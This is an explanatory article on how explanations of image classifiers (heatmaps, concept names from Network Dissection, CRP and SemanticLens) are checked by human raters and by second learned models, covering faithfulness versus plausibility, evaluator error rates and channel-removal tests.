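# Checking explanations of image classifiers with a second learned model

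## What a second model is asked to check

An explanation of an image classifier is an account of why it gave a particular picture its label. Some explanations mark a part of the picture, some name visual properties such as "stripes" or "green leaves", and many do both. Researchers want these explanations because a modern classifier computes its answer from millions of numbers learned in training and contains no written rule such as "striped, therefore a zebra". Even when its answer is correct, the classifier may have relied on a watermark in the corner of the photograph instead of the animal.

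An explanation can be wrong, so it needs checking. Because checking by hand is slow, researchers now often give part of the work to a second learned model, the evaluator. Depending on the system, the evaluator names a highlighted region, judges whether a proposed name fits, or predicts how people would rate the explanation. The value of its output depends on what information it receives and which question can be answered from that information.

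### Classifiers, heatmaps and concepts

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Much of the work on explanations concerns convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. Each layer has many small filters. A filter slides across the output of the previous layer and produces a map with high values wherever its pattern occurs. The filter and its map together make up a channel. Channels near the input tend to respond to edges and colours, and channels near the output can respond to parts of objects. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one channel that responds to a cat's tail and another to the contour of its legs.

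A heatmap, the usual form of region-based explanation, colours the picture by importance. One widely used method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built from the channels of the last convolutional layer. Write $A^k$ for the map of channel $k$ and $y^c$ for the classifier's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score would respond to a small change at each of the $Z$ positions in the map, and averages these values into one weight per channel. It then adds the maps together using those weights and sets negative values to zero:

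$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the older networks in that work, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the picture. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that it does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The low resolution and the sum over $k$ both contribute to this problem. If a channel for stripes and a channel for pointed ears both respond on the cat's head, the heatmap merges them into one warm patch.

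In this literature, a concept is a visual property that people can name, and a concept-based explanation lists such properties with a weight for each. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built concepts into the classifier. Their model has the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the picture $x$ into concept scores and $f$ predicts the label from those scores alone. They used ten concepts for knee x-rays, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and 112 attributes for bird photographs, such as wing colour and beak shape. A radiologist can overwrite the score for "bone spur" and see whether the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

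That edit shows whether the prediction depends on the score labelled "bone spur", but not whether the score depends on actual bone spurs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the pixels and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This could happen with the bird data because Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by giving every bird of a species the same attributes. Training would therefore not penalise a model that recognised a crow by its beak and then reported black wings.

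The original design also required people to annotate the concepts in the training pictures. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models that connect images with text have removed that requirement, and CLIP has become the predominant choice. CLIP is a vision-language model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector $u$, another turns a text into a vector $v$, and the similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

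$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For each batch of $N$ image-text pairs, CLIP's training raises the similarity score of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. After training, one can score a cropped region against a list of phrases and take the phrase with the highest score. The score reflects which texts accompany which pictures on the internet. This is often a good guide to what a region shows, although CLIP was not trained on region labels.

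Concept relevance propagation (CRP) splits the single heatmap into separate heatmaps for individual channels. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) extended an older technique that starts with the score for a class and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of unit $j$, then $i$ receives the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ of the relevance of $j$, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. CRP selects one channel, blocks the flow through all the other channels in that layer, and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The sum of the values in the resulting heatmap measures the channel's share in the prediction. To find out what the channel stands for, a researcher collects the pictures in which it had the most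 relevance, crops them to the relevant part, and looks for what they have in common.

### Three questions about one bird

One of the pictures that Achtibat and colleagues analyse shows a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, which the classifier labels correctly. An ordinary heatmap puts the most weight on the head, in particular on the black eye and a red stripe. Suppose that an explanation of this prediction marks the head and adds the words "red stripe". Someone who wants to check it has three things to find out:

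1. Does the marked region show a red stripe?
2. Did the classifier use the marked region?
3. Did the classifier use the region because of the red stripe?

The first question depends only on the picture. If the dataset has labelled pixels, a program can answer it by measuring how much the region overlaps the labelled object. Otherwise, a person or a vision model has to judge.

The second question is about the classifier. The heatmap is already an attempt to answer it, but it can be wrong. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most heatmap methods in the Grad-CAM family still assigned importance to that part. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, as they should, but those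 from another method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same even when none of the learned weights were left.

The third question is narrower. The heatmap of the flicker does not show whether colour or shape made the difference, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. It also does not distinguish this bird from other species, since heatmaps of birds almost always highlight the head or upper body. CRP gave more detail. It located a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head and two "dots" channels on the torso, and the dotted texture was the most relevant feature. An explanation that mentioned only the red stripe would have described the picture correctly but left out the largest contribution. The channel names are less reliable than the relevance scores, because Achtibat and colleagues say they chose the names by their own subjective reading of the example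 pictures.

An evaluator given only the photograph, the marked region and the words "red stripe" cannot distinguish a classifier that responds to the red from one that responds to the outline of the head if their heatmaps are the same. It receives identical inputs in both cases, so its verdict must also be identical, apart from random variation in its output, however accurately it perceives the image.

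For a study with human participants, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, only one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. The border is visible whichever classifier processes the image, so an evaluator that confirms "black border" is correct in both cases, but its confirmation doesn't show which classifier depends on the border.

Some evaluators receive more information. In the system of Kůr and colleagues, a language model that takes images as well as text also gets the predicted class, the classifier's confidence and the relevance score that CRP computed for the channel. The language model can repeat this information but can't test it, so any support for the claim that the classifier used the concept comes from CRP, not the language model.

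Even inside the classifier, a pattern can be present without being used. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all responded to buttons and keys, so "this region shows buttons" would have been a correct verdict for each. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it, and another channel responded but contributed nothing.

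A user learns somewhat more from a negative verdict, because if an explanation points to a red stripe where there is none, at least the name is wrong. But the classifier may still have used that region. In another network, the same researchers found a channel that mainly detects lettering, such as watermarks on stock photographs, but also helps the network recognise a puma's whiskers. An evaluator would be right to reject "lettering" for the puma, even though the channel helped the network recognise it.

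To learn what the classifier used, one has to change the classifier or its input and see what happens, because looking at the picture is not enough. For example, a heatmap for a picture of a safe marked a horizontal band where a watermark lay. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant in that band, one after another, and recorded the classifier's confidence. They found that the watermark had helped, but the classifier could recognise the safe without it.

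### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for describing explanations, "faithful" and "plausible", come from a paper about language software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

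Their argument is that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation reflected it would not need the explanation. Human judgement of an explanation therefore measures plausibility, and so does agreement with labels that people supplied. The same applies to an evaluator that learned from human captions or ratings and has no access to the classifier. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for example, Gemini 3 Pro, a multimodal language model from Google DeepMind, sorts a vocabulary of concepts into relevant and irrelevant for a given class. The paper correctly treats this as a measure of plausibility, since whether whiskers are relevant to cats depends on cats, not on the classifier.

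Although an accurate classifier presumably attends to sensible things, a user cannot infer that an explanation is faithful from how plausible it looks. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner that went with a particular class. They then trained classifiers so that the heatmaps would fall on the clothing. The measure of how much importance lay on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Better-looking heatmaps did not reliably do better on tests of faithfulness either. The data were synthetic, and training directly on heatmaps is an unusually strong pressure to make them look good, so the result does not show that plausible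 explanations are generally unfaithful.

The black-border study supports the same conclusion. Participants had to say whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, they were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With Integrated Gradients, which produces fine-grained heatmaps, they were right in 53.7% and 49.7%, about what guessing would give. Yet the people who saw those heatmaps reported the highest confidence in their answers and rated the explanations among the clearest. CRP received the lowest clarity ratings.

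Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, treat an explanation as faithful to the extent that a simple function, the surrogate, can recover the classifier's output from it. Others use deletion tests, which remove what the explanation identifies as important and measure how much the classifier's score falls, though Kumar and Ahuja argue that these are unreliable. Both methods use the classifier's output, and both can count against an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires any check to be able to count against an explanation, because a test that cannot refute an explanation gives it no support. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will fail in some cases.

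An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still unintelligible to the person who has to act on it, as Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Plausibility is therefore also worth measuring, as long as nobody reports the result as faithfulness.

### Why people do not do all the checking

People can judge whether a region shows a concept, and for a handful of pictures they should. But a single network layer can hold hundreds of channels, each with its own example pictures, so there can be too many to check by hand. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, name dependence on manual inspection as an obstacle to studying large modern networks. Kůr and colleagues make the same complaint about CRP, where an expert has to look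 through the example pictures and think of a name for each channel.

Testing properly whether a name fits a channel requires checking every picture in the test set for the concept, including those that don't activate the channel. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that with three paid raters per picture, this would cost about $600 for one channel and one name, and $108,000 for the paper's full comparison of naming methods.

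The raters also made mistakes, in about 13% of judgements. When a concept is rare, that error rate can produce far more false reports than correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 pictures contain a lizard, a single rater would find 87 of them and report about 1,290 lizards in pictures that have none. A majority vote of three raters, if their errors are independent, would still report about 460 false lizards and 95 real ones.

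Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost of human checking to $720 by choosing more carefully which pictures to show and by using a statistical model of rater error to combine the ratings. To choose the pictures, they used SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, to estimate in advance which ones were likely to contain the concept. Even this cheaper form of human checking therefore uses a second model, though people give the final verdict.

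Opinions about whole explanations take no less work to collect. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained 24 participants and gathered 633,000 ratings from them, using a protocol that a psychologist helped design. They describe user studies as very costly, hard to reproduce, and often unfeasible when the raters need special training, as in medicine.

### When the evaluator errs

It is practical to run an evaluator on every picture, but it makes errors, and the reliability of its acceptances depends on how many of the explanations it receives are correct. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of the highlights that truly show the named concept and 15% of those that do not. If 800 of 1,000 highlights are true matches, it accepts 720 of them and 30 of the 200 false ones, so 96% of its acceptances are right. If a weaker explanation method produces only 400 true matches in 1,000 highlights, the same evaluator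 accepts 360 true ones and 90 false ones, so 80% of its acceptances are right.

The raw acceptance rate misleads in a different way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the bias for language models that mark written answers as correct or incorrect, and the same arithmetic applies to highlights. If $\theta$ is the true share of matches, $q_1$ the rate at which the evaluator accepts true matches and $q_0$ the rate at which it rejects false ones, the expected acceptance rate is

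$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

With $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, this becomes $p = 0.75\,\theta + 0.15$. The better explanation method, with 80% true matches, gets an acceptance rate of 75%, and the weaker one, with 40%, gets 45%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. This evaluator's acceptance rate is higher than the true match rate when fewer than 60% of the highlights match, and lower when more do. If an evaluator accepts everything, $p$ is 1 however many highlights match.

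The bias can be corrected by solving for $\theta$, which gives $(p - 0.15)/0.75$ and recovers the correct values of 80% and 40%. But this requires knowing the two error rates, and estimating them takes a calibration set of items that both people and the evaluator have labelled. In one setting from Lee and colleagues, with a somewhat less accurate evaluator, about 200 such items narrow the confidence interval to a width of 0.1. This is a modest amount of human work compared with labelling everything, but a study that reports only how often its evaluator answered yes has not done it.

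All of these figures concern whether a region matches a name. If the classifier had ignored the named concept in all 1,000 pictures and used the background instead, the evaluator would have accepted the same 750 highlights, and 96% of its acceptances would still have been right.

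## Network Dissection: labelling regions with a segmentation network

Network Dissection labels the channels of an image classifier with concepts. It finds the regions where each channel responds most strongly in many images, then searches for a concept that occupies the same regions. In the first version, people outlined the concepts by hand. A later version used a second neural network to outline them, making it an early example of a learned evaluator.

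### Matching channels to hand-drawn masks

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of the pictures, annotators had marked the pixels that belong to each concept. These marks form a mask, a map of the picture with a 1 wherever there is, say, a lamp and a 0 everywhere else. Scene and texture labels cover whole pictures, and a program assigned the colour names.

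To name channel $k$, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run every Broden picture through the classifier and record the channel's value at each position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of those values exceed.
3. Enlarge the channel's coarse map to the size of the mask and keep the positions that reach the threshold. This gives the channel a mask of its own, $M_k(x)$, for each picture $x$.
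4. Compare $M_k$ with the mask $L_c$ of every concept $c$, and take the concept with the best score as the channel's name.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all images in the dataset, so a close match in a single image is not enough to label a channel. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector of a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04.

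### How weak a match can pass

Suppose a lamp covers 100 pixels and a channel highlights 100 pixels, 60 of them on the lamp. The union is 140 pixels and the score is 60/140, or 0.43. If only 8 of the highlighted pixels fall on the lamp, the union is 192 pixels and the score is 0.042. The channel still passes, although 92% of the pixels it highlights are outside the lamp.

A channel can also score low even when it highlights only the right concept, because step 2 limits the highlighted area to about 0.5% of all positions. If trees cover 10% of the pixels in the dataset, a channel that highlights only trees can score at most 0.5/10, or 0.05. If a concept covers more than 12.5%, even a channel that highlights nothing else will fail. (These figures ignore that the method leaves out pictures without labels of the relevant type.) A score of 0.05 may therefore come from a channel that highlights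 only trees or from one that mostly misses lamps.

Bau and colleagues tested whether almost any channel would match at least one of the 1,197 concepts at the 0.04 threshold. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, they replaced the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those channels. The mixing was a rotation that the next layer can undo exactly, so the network's predictions need not change. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Most of the labels therefore depend on something particular to the original channels, though some random mixtures still matched a concept.

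The researchers also showed paid raters 15 pictures with a channel's strongest regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The comparison covered only channels that people had been able to describe, 194 of the 256 in the last layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of the work, reports that raters accepted 75% of the object names in the last layer but only 39% of the texture names. Some mismatches between the method and the human descriptions are differences of wording more than mistakes. For one channel, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

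### A segmentation network draws the masks

Hand-drawn masks limit the method to pictures that someone has annotated. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed that limit by using a segmentation network, a model that assigns labels to the individual pixels of a picture, trained on a collection of annotated scenes called ADE20K. According to the project page, this let them examine a classifier on the same pictures it was trained on, and also examine networks that generate pictures, whose output has no human-drawn masks.

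The classifier in this study was VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The threshold was looser than before, at the top 1% of a channel's values. The segmentation network could label 1,825 concepts, more than Broden, but 1,340 of them are "parts" made by splitting each of its 335 object classes into top, bottom, left and right halves. The new list has no textures or scenes, so the segmentation network could not have named a channel "chequered", as happened with one channel in 2017. If a channel responds to something outside the vocabulary, the method gives it the nearest available name or none.

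Bau and colleagues scored all 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The channels that scored at least 0.04 matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These figures count concepts rather than channels, since several channels can match the same concept, as happened with "airplane" and "head".

One of the airplane channels could distinguish airplanes from other objects even though its overlap with the segmented airplanes was just 0.09. The classifier had been trained only on labels for places, such as "airfield" and "hangar", and never on the label "airplane". The researchers took pictures from ImageNet, a separate dataset with human labels, and used only the channel's peak value to separate airliners and warplanes from other objects. This was right 85.6% of the time, averaged over the two groups. The check did not use the segmentation network, so it supports the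 channel's name independently.

The segmentation network receives only the photograph, and the IoU formula then compares its output with the classifier's channels. Its mistakes can still affect the channels' labels. Measured against human masks, its mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. Scattered mistakes mostly lower the scores, so a channel that detected lamps perfectly would get a mediocre score if the segmentation network missed many of the lamps. Consistent mistakes are worse because they can change the labels. If the network regularly labelled bright clouds as snow, a cloud channel could be labelled "snow", and its score would not reveal the error.

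Still, anyone with human masks can measure these errors for each concept, which is harder with an evaluator that rates an explanation as a whole. The averages above are not the error rate of the names. To estimate that, one would name the same channels twice on the same pictures, once from human masks and once from the network's, and count how often the names differ.

### Removing channels

Neither kind of mask shows whether the classifier uses a channel. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must take away or change the concept's role in the prediction. Overlap is relevant only to the first condition. To test the second, researchers switch channels off and measure what the classifier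 can no longer do.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one channel at a time from a version of AlexNet trained on places. Removing a channel that responded to beds lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4% because it is an average over 365 classes. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

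The 2020 study removed groups of channels from VGG-16, setting their output to zero without retraining. Bau and colleagues first ranked the channels by how much the removal of each one alone hurt a given class on the training pictures, then tested the groups on held-out pictures. For "ski resort", the four most important channels carried the names snow, mountain, house and tree. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave these results:

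| Channels kept in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against all other places | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

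This is good evidence that the classifier depends on those channels. It is weaker evidence that the channels detect the concepts they are labelled with, because Bau and colleagues picked them by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, not by label. If the "snow" channel responds to any large white surface, removing it would produce the same numbers. A more direct test would remove every channel labelled "snow" and check whether accuracy falls more for snowy places than for others. Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on a network that generates pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 channels that overlapped most with trees, and the area of trees in the pictures shrank by 53.3%.

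In 2018, Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple model to predict which of a classifier's 365 classes would lose the most accuracy if a given channel were removed, based on the channel's overlap scores with all the concepts. On channels from two networks not used in the fitting, the prediction was right 38.7% of the time, so overlap scores do carry information about what a channel does. A channel's highest overlap score was a poorer guide to how much accuracy a class could lose when the channel was removed, possibly because channels that match a concept well tend to contribute to many classes.

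A channel's name can also be accurate for ordinary photographs but wrong for altered ones. Bau and colleagues changed a picture of a ski resort so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet the classifier classified it as a bedroom. Activity in the snow, mountain, house and tree channels fell, while channels for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were none. An explanation built from the channel names would have identified the channels that drove the prediction but misdescribed what they were responding to, citing a bed that was not in the picture.

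### Does a named channel represent its concept?

Freiesleben doubts that individual channels represent human concepts, and much of the criticism concerns the 2017 results. The threshold of 0.04 is given without justification, and even the best examples score only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of the channels pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a matching channel. Other concepts have far too many, with up to 37 channels labelled "airplane". On the channels' function, Freiesleben reads the 2018 removals as showing an average loss of around 8% for a class, and infers that removing all 37 airplane channels would probably do little harm.

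Some of this is too strong. A results page for AlexNet from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method, lists 99 of 256 channels (39%) at or above the IoU threshold of 0.04, covering 61 concepts. Many of them barely pass, including six "tree" channels with scores from 0.04 to 0.06. An IoU of 0.30 also doesn't mean that a channel is on target only 30% of the time, because the method lets a channel highlight only a small part of each picture.

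The inference from single channels to groups is the weakest step. Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing the five channels most important to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference. The 2020 results, which Freiesleben does not discuss, show an even sharper contrast. But both studies chose channels by how much removing them hurt accuracy, so we don't know what removing the 37 airplane channels would do.

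On the central claim, though, the removal results partly support Freiesleben. If it takes the removal of 20 channels to reduce the classifier's accuracy on a class to chance, the information it uses to recognise that class is spread over many channels, and any one channel's name explains a limited part of the decision. The names are best treated as hypotheses, some well supported, about what each channel responds to, and the removals as separate evidence that the channel matters.

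### Five people name the same regions

A segmentation network always gives the same region the same name, which may suggest that there is only one correct name. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let people choose the names instead. They took a classifier of bird species and attached a small surrogate network that reproduced its score for each species from five features instead of 4,096, with almost no change in accuracy. For each picture, they drew a heatmap for each of the few features that together supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence. Five annotators then sorted the heatmaps for 12 species into groups and named each group. They could leave out any heatmap that made no sense.

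For most species, the annotators left between 20% and 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, often because the highlight fell on the background or the edge of the picture. They largely agreed about which ones to skip. Most often all five named a heatmap, and the next most common outcome was that none did. But one prediction could involve several heatmaps, so most annotators produced a complete explanation for fewer than half of the pictures.

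The annotators agreed fairly well on how to group the heatmaps. When the researchers matched each group from one annotator with at most one group from another, the matched groups accounted for 78% of the heatmaps that both had named. When they let one group match several smaller ones, the figure rose to 91%.

Annotators agreed less on the names. Within the one-to-one pairs of groups, the two names meant the same thing for only 57% of the heatmaps. Multiplying the two averages suggests that two annotators put a heatmap in corresponding groups with equivalent names about 44% of the time. Most of the remaining names differed in how much they included, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also counted pairs in which one name covered part of the other, agreement within the matched groups rose to 97.8%.

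This helps explain why the 2017 raters accepted 91% of other people's descriptions. A person who would have written "wing and eye" for a region may well say yes when asked whether "wing" fits it. Likewise, an evaluator can accept a name when several other names would be just as good.

A single name was often not enough to describe a feature, either. On average, a feature's most common concept accounted for only 37% to 77% of the heatmaps that the annotator named for it, depending on the species. The same feature could highlight an eye in one picture and a wing in another.

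The choice of words can affect what a user concludes about the classifier. For the black-capped vireo, a small songbird, one annotator's names produced the explanation "eye" for 88% of the pictures, which might make a user worry that the classifier ignores the rest of the bird. "Head" would sound less alarming. The annotators agreed less on wording for this species than for most of the others, and the names in matched groups were equivalent for only 35% of the heatmaps.

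## SemanticLens: naming a classifier's parts with a vision-language model

A vision-language model can name things that a segmentation network's fixed list of labels leaves out. SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues developed largely at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, uses a CLIP-type model to name a classifier's individual neurons. It then checks whether the neurons behind a prediction respond to things that ought to matter. In work on convolutional networks, a "neuron" usually means a whole channel, with its activation map reduced to one number per image.

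### From example pictures to a name

SemanticLens names a neuron in four steps:

1. Run a dataset through the classifier and keep the pictures to which the neuron responds most strongly. On ImageNet, about 30 pictures are enough for a stable result.
2. Crop each picture to the part that drove the neuron. The crop leaves out areas to which CRP assigns less than 1% of the highest relevance value.
3. Turn each crop into a vector with the image half of the CLIP-type model, and average the vectors.
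4. Turn the candidate phrases into vectors with the text half, and pick the phrase whose vector is most similar to the average.

Write $E_k$ for the crops of neuron $k$, $F$ for the CLIP-type model, $t$ for a candidate phrase and $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt. The neuron's vector and its alignment with the phrase are then

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x), \qquad a_k(t) = \cos\big(\vartheta_k, F(t)\big) - \cos\big(\vartheta_k, F(\varnothing)\big)$$

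Averaging partly cancels out details that vary from crop to crop, such as the background, and keeps what the crops share. The subtraction corrects for the wording of the prompts, because phrases go into templates such as "an image of a close up of", which have some similarity to any picture even when empty. If a neuron's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with "palm tree" in the template and 0.19 with the empty template, the alignment is 0.05. If no phrase does better than the empty template, the neuron stays unnamed.

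The CLIP-type model receives only the crops and the phrases, not the classifier's weights or predictions. The classifier still affects the result because its neuron determines which crops are used. But none of the crops come from pictures that left the neuron inactive, so they can't show whether the neuron stays inactive for some pictures that fit the name. The crops and phrases also don't show whether a prediction depends on the neuron, so Dreyer and colleagues take that from CRP's relevance scores.

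Once every neuron has a vector, a user can search the classifier with text. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the query "person" brought up one neuron that responded to hijabs and another that responded to dark skin. The second was relevant to the class "steel drum", a possible fairness problem that accuracy would not reveal. Of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer, 146 were labeled "dog". No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which Dreyer and colleagues interpreted as a gap in what the classifier had learned. The same result could also arise if the CLIP-type model represented the breeds poorly.

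Parts of a classifier with similar vectors may still function differently. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish lie close together in the CLIP-type model's space, but that a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may treat their stripes very differently.

### The ox audit

An audit with SemanticLens starts from two lists of phrases, one valid and one spurious. For the ImageNet class "ox", the valid list included "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body", and the spurious list included "palm tree", "Indian person" and "watermark". Some of the spurious phrases came from neurons that were relevant to "ox" but that the method could not name, because they matched nothing in the vocabulary better than the empty prompt. Dreyer and colleagues looked at these neurons' example pictures by hand and found palm trees, Indian people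 and watermarks, which all tend to appear with oxen in the dataset, for instance in pictures of farmers ploughing.

The four naming steps work without human intervention, which is how Fraunhofer HHI (2025) describes the method in announcing its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The audit, however, needs people to write the lists and to look at whatever matches neither.

Each neuron then gets two scores, its best alignment with any phrase in the valid list $V$ and its best alignment with any phrase in the spurious list $S$:

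$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{t \in V} a_k(t), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{t \in S} a_k(t)$$

Ideally, every neuron relevant to the class would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. Each score is a maximum over its list of phrases, so adding phrases can raise the score but never lower it. The same classifier will therefore tend to look better aligned to an auditor with a longer valid list, and a neuron that responds to a legitimate feature nobody listed will look unaligned.

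The audit found relevant neurons for curved horns and for short, rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test how much the spurious features alone affect the "ox" score, Dreyer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures that contained them but no ox. They compared the classifier's "ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real pictures of oxen, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen ox picture scores higher than a randomly chosen generated one. An AUC of 1 means complete separation and 0.5 means none.

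The AUC was above 0.98 for pictures with only one spurious feature and fell to 0.91 for pictures with a person, a cart and palm trees together. So the classifier almost never mistakes a palm tree alone for an ox. The stronger evidence that it relies on these features is that "ox" was among its top five classes, out of 1,000, for more than half of the pictures with all three. Measuring how much the palm trees contribute when an ox is present would also require editing them out of the ox pictures and seeing how far the score falls.

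Dreyer and colleagues repeated the alignment step for 26 more ImageNet classes and found none in which all the relevant neurons aligned with valid concepts. The classifier used snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an African American person for "steel drum". Snow is a reasonable clue to a shovel in most photographs, though it fails when the shovel is in a garden shed. Associating an instrument with a person's skin colour is more worrying, because it is objectionable even when it raises accuracy. The alignment scores don't capture this difference, so someone has to decide which cases matter.

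The method also worked less well on some classifiers, such as VGG-16, an older network with fewer neurons per layer. Many of its neurons aligned with neither list. Some of these respond to several unrelated things, and the average of their example pictures isn't close to any single phrase.

### Rulers and red skin

In the medical audit, Dreyer and colleagues also tried to repair what they found. The classifier was a VGG-16 that sorted close-up photographs of skin into melanoma and "other". The valid list drew on the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to spot melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving), and included phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". The spurious list held artefacts that earlier studies had reported, including hairs, plasters, rulers and reddish skin. A dermatologist could write both lists without knowing anything about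 neural networks, but reading the scores still takes some training.

SemanticLens used a CLIP-type model trained on skin lesions as the evaluator. The model matched neurons in the classifier to rulers, blue plasters and red skin. According to CRP, the classifier relied heavily on red skin and plasters when it predicted "other", while the ruler neurons were slightly more relevant for melanoma. The classifier could therefore miss a melanoma on reddened skin.

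They tried two repairs. The first removed the neurons whose labels matched the artefacts, 40 of the 512 in the second-to-last layer, without retraining. The second retrained the classifier after removing training pictures with artefacts and pasting artefacts at random onto others, so that a ruler or plaster no longer predicted anything. Both raised accuracy on pictures without artefacts, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

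They then added artefacts to clean test pictures, using rulers and plasters cut out of real photographs and a reddish tint for the skin. Removing the neurons had helped only a little. The tint still lowered the pruned classifier's accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. Only retraining made the classifier much less sensitive to the artefacts.

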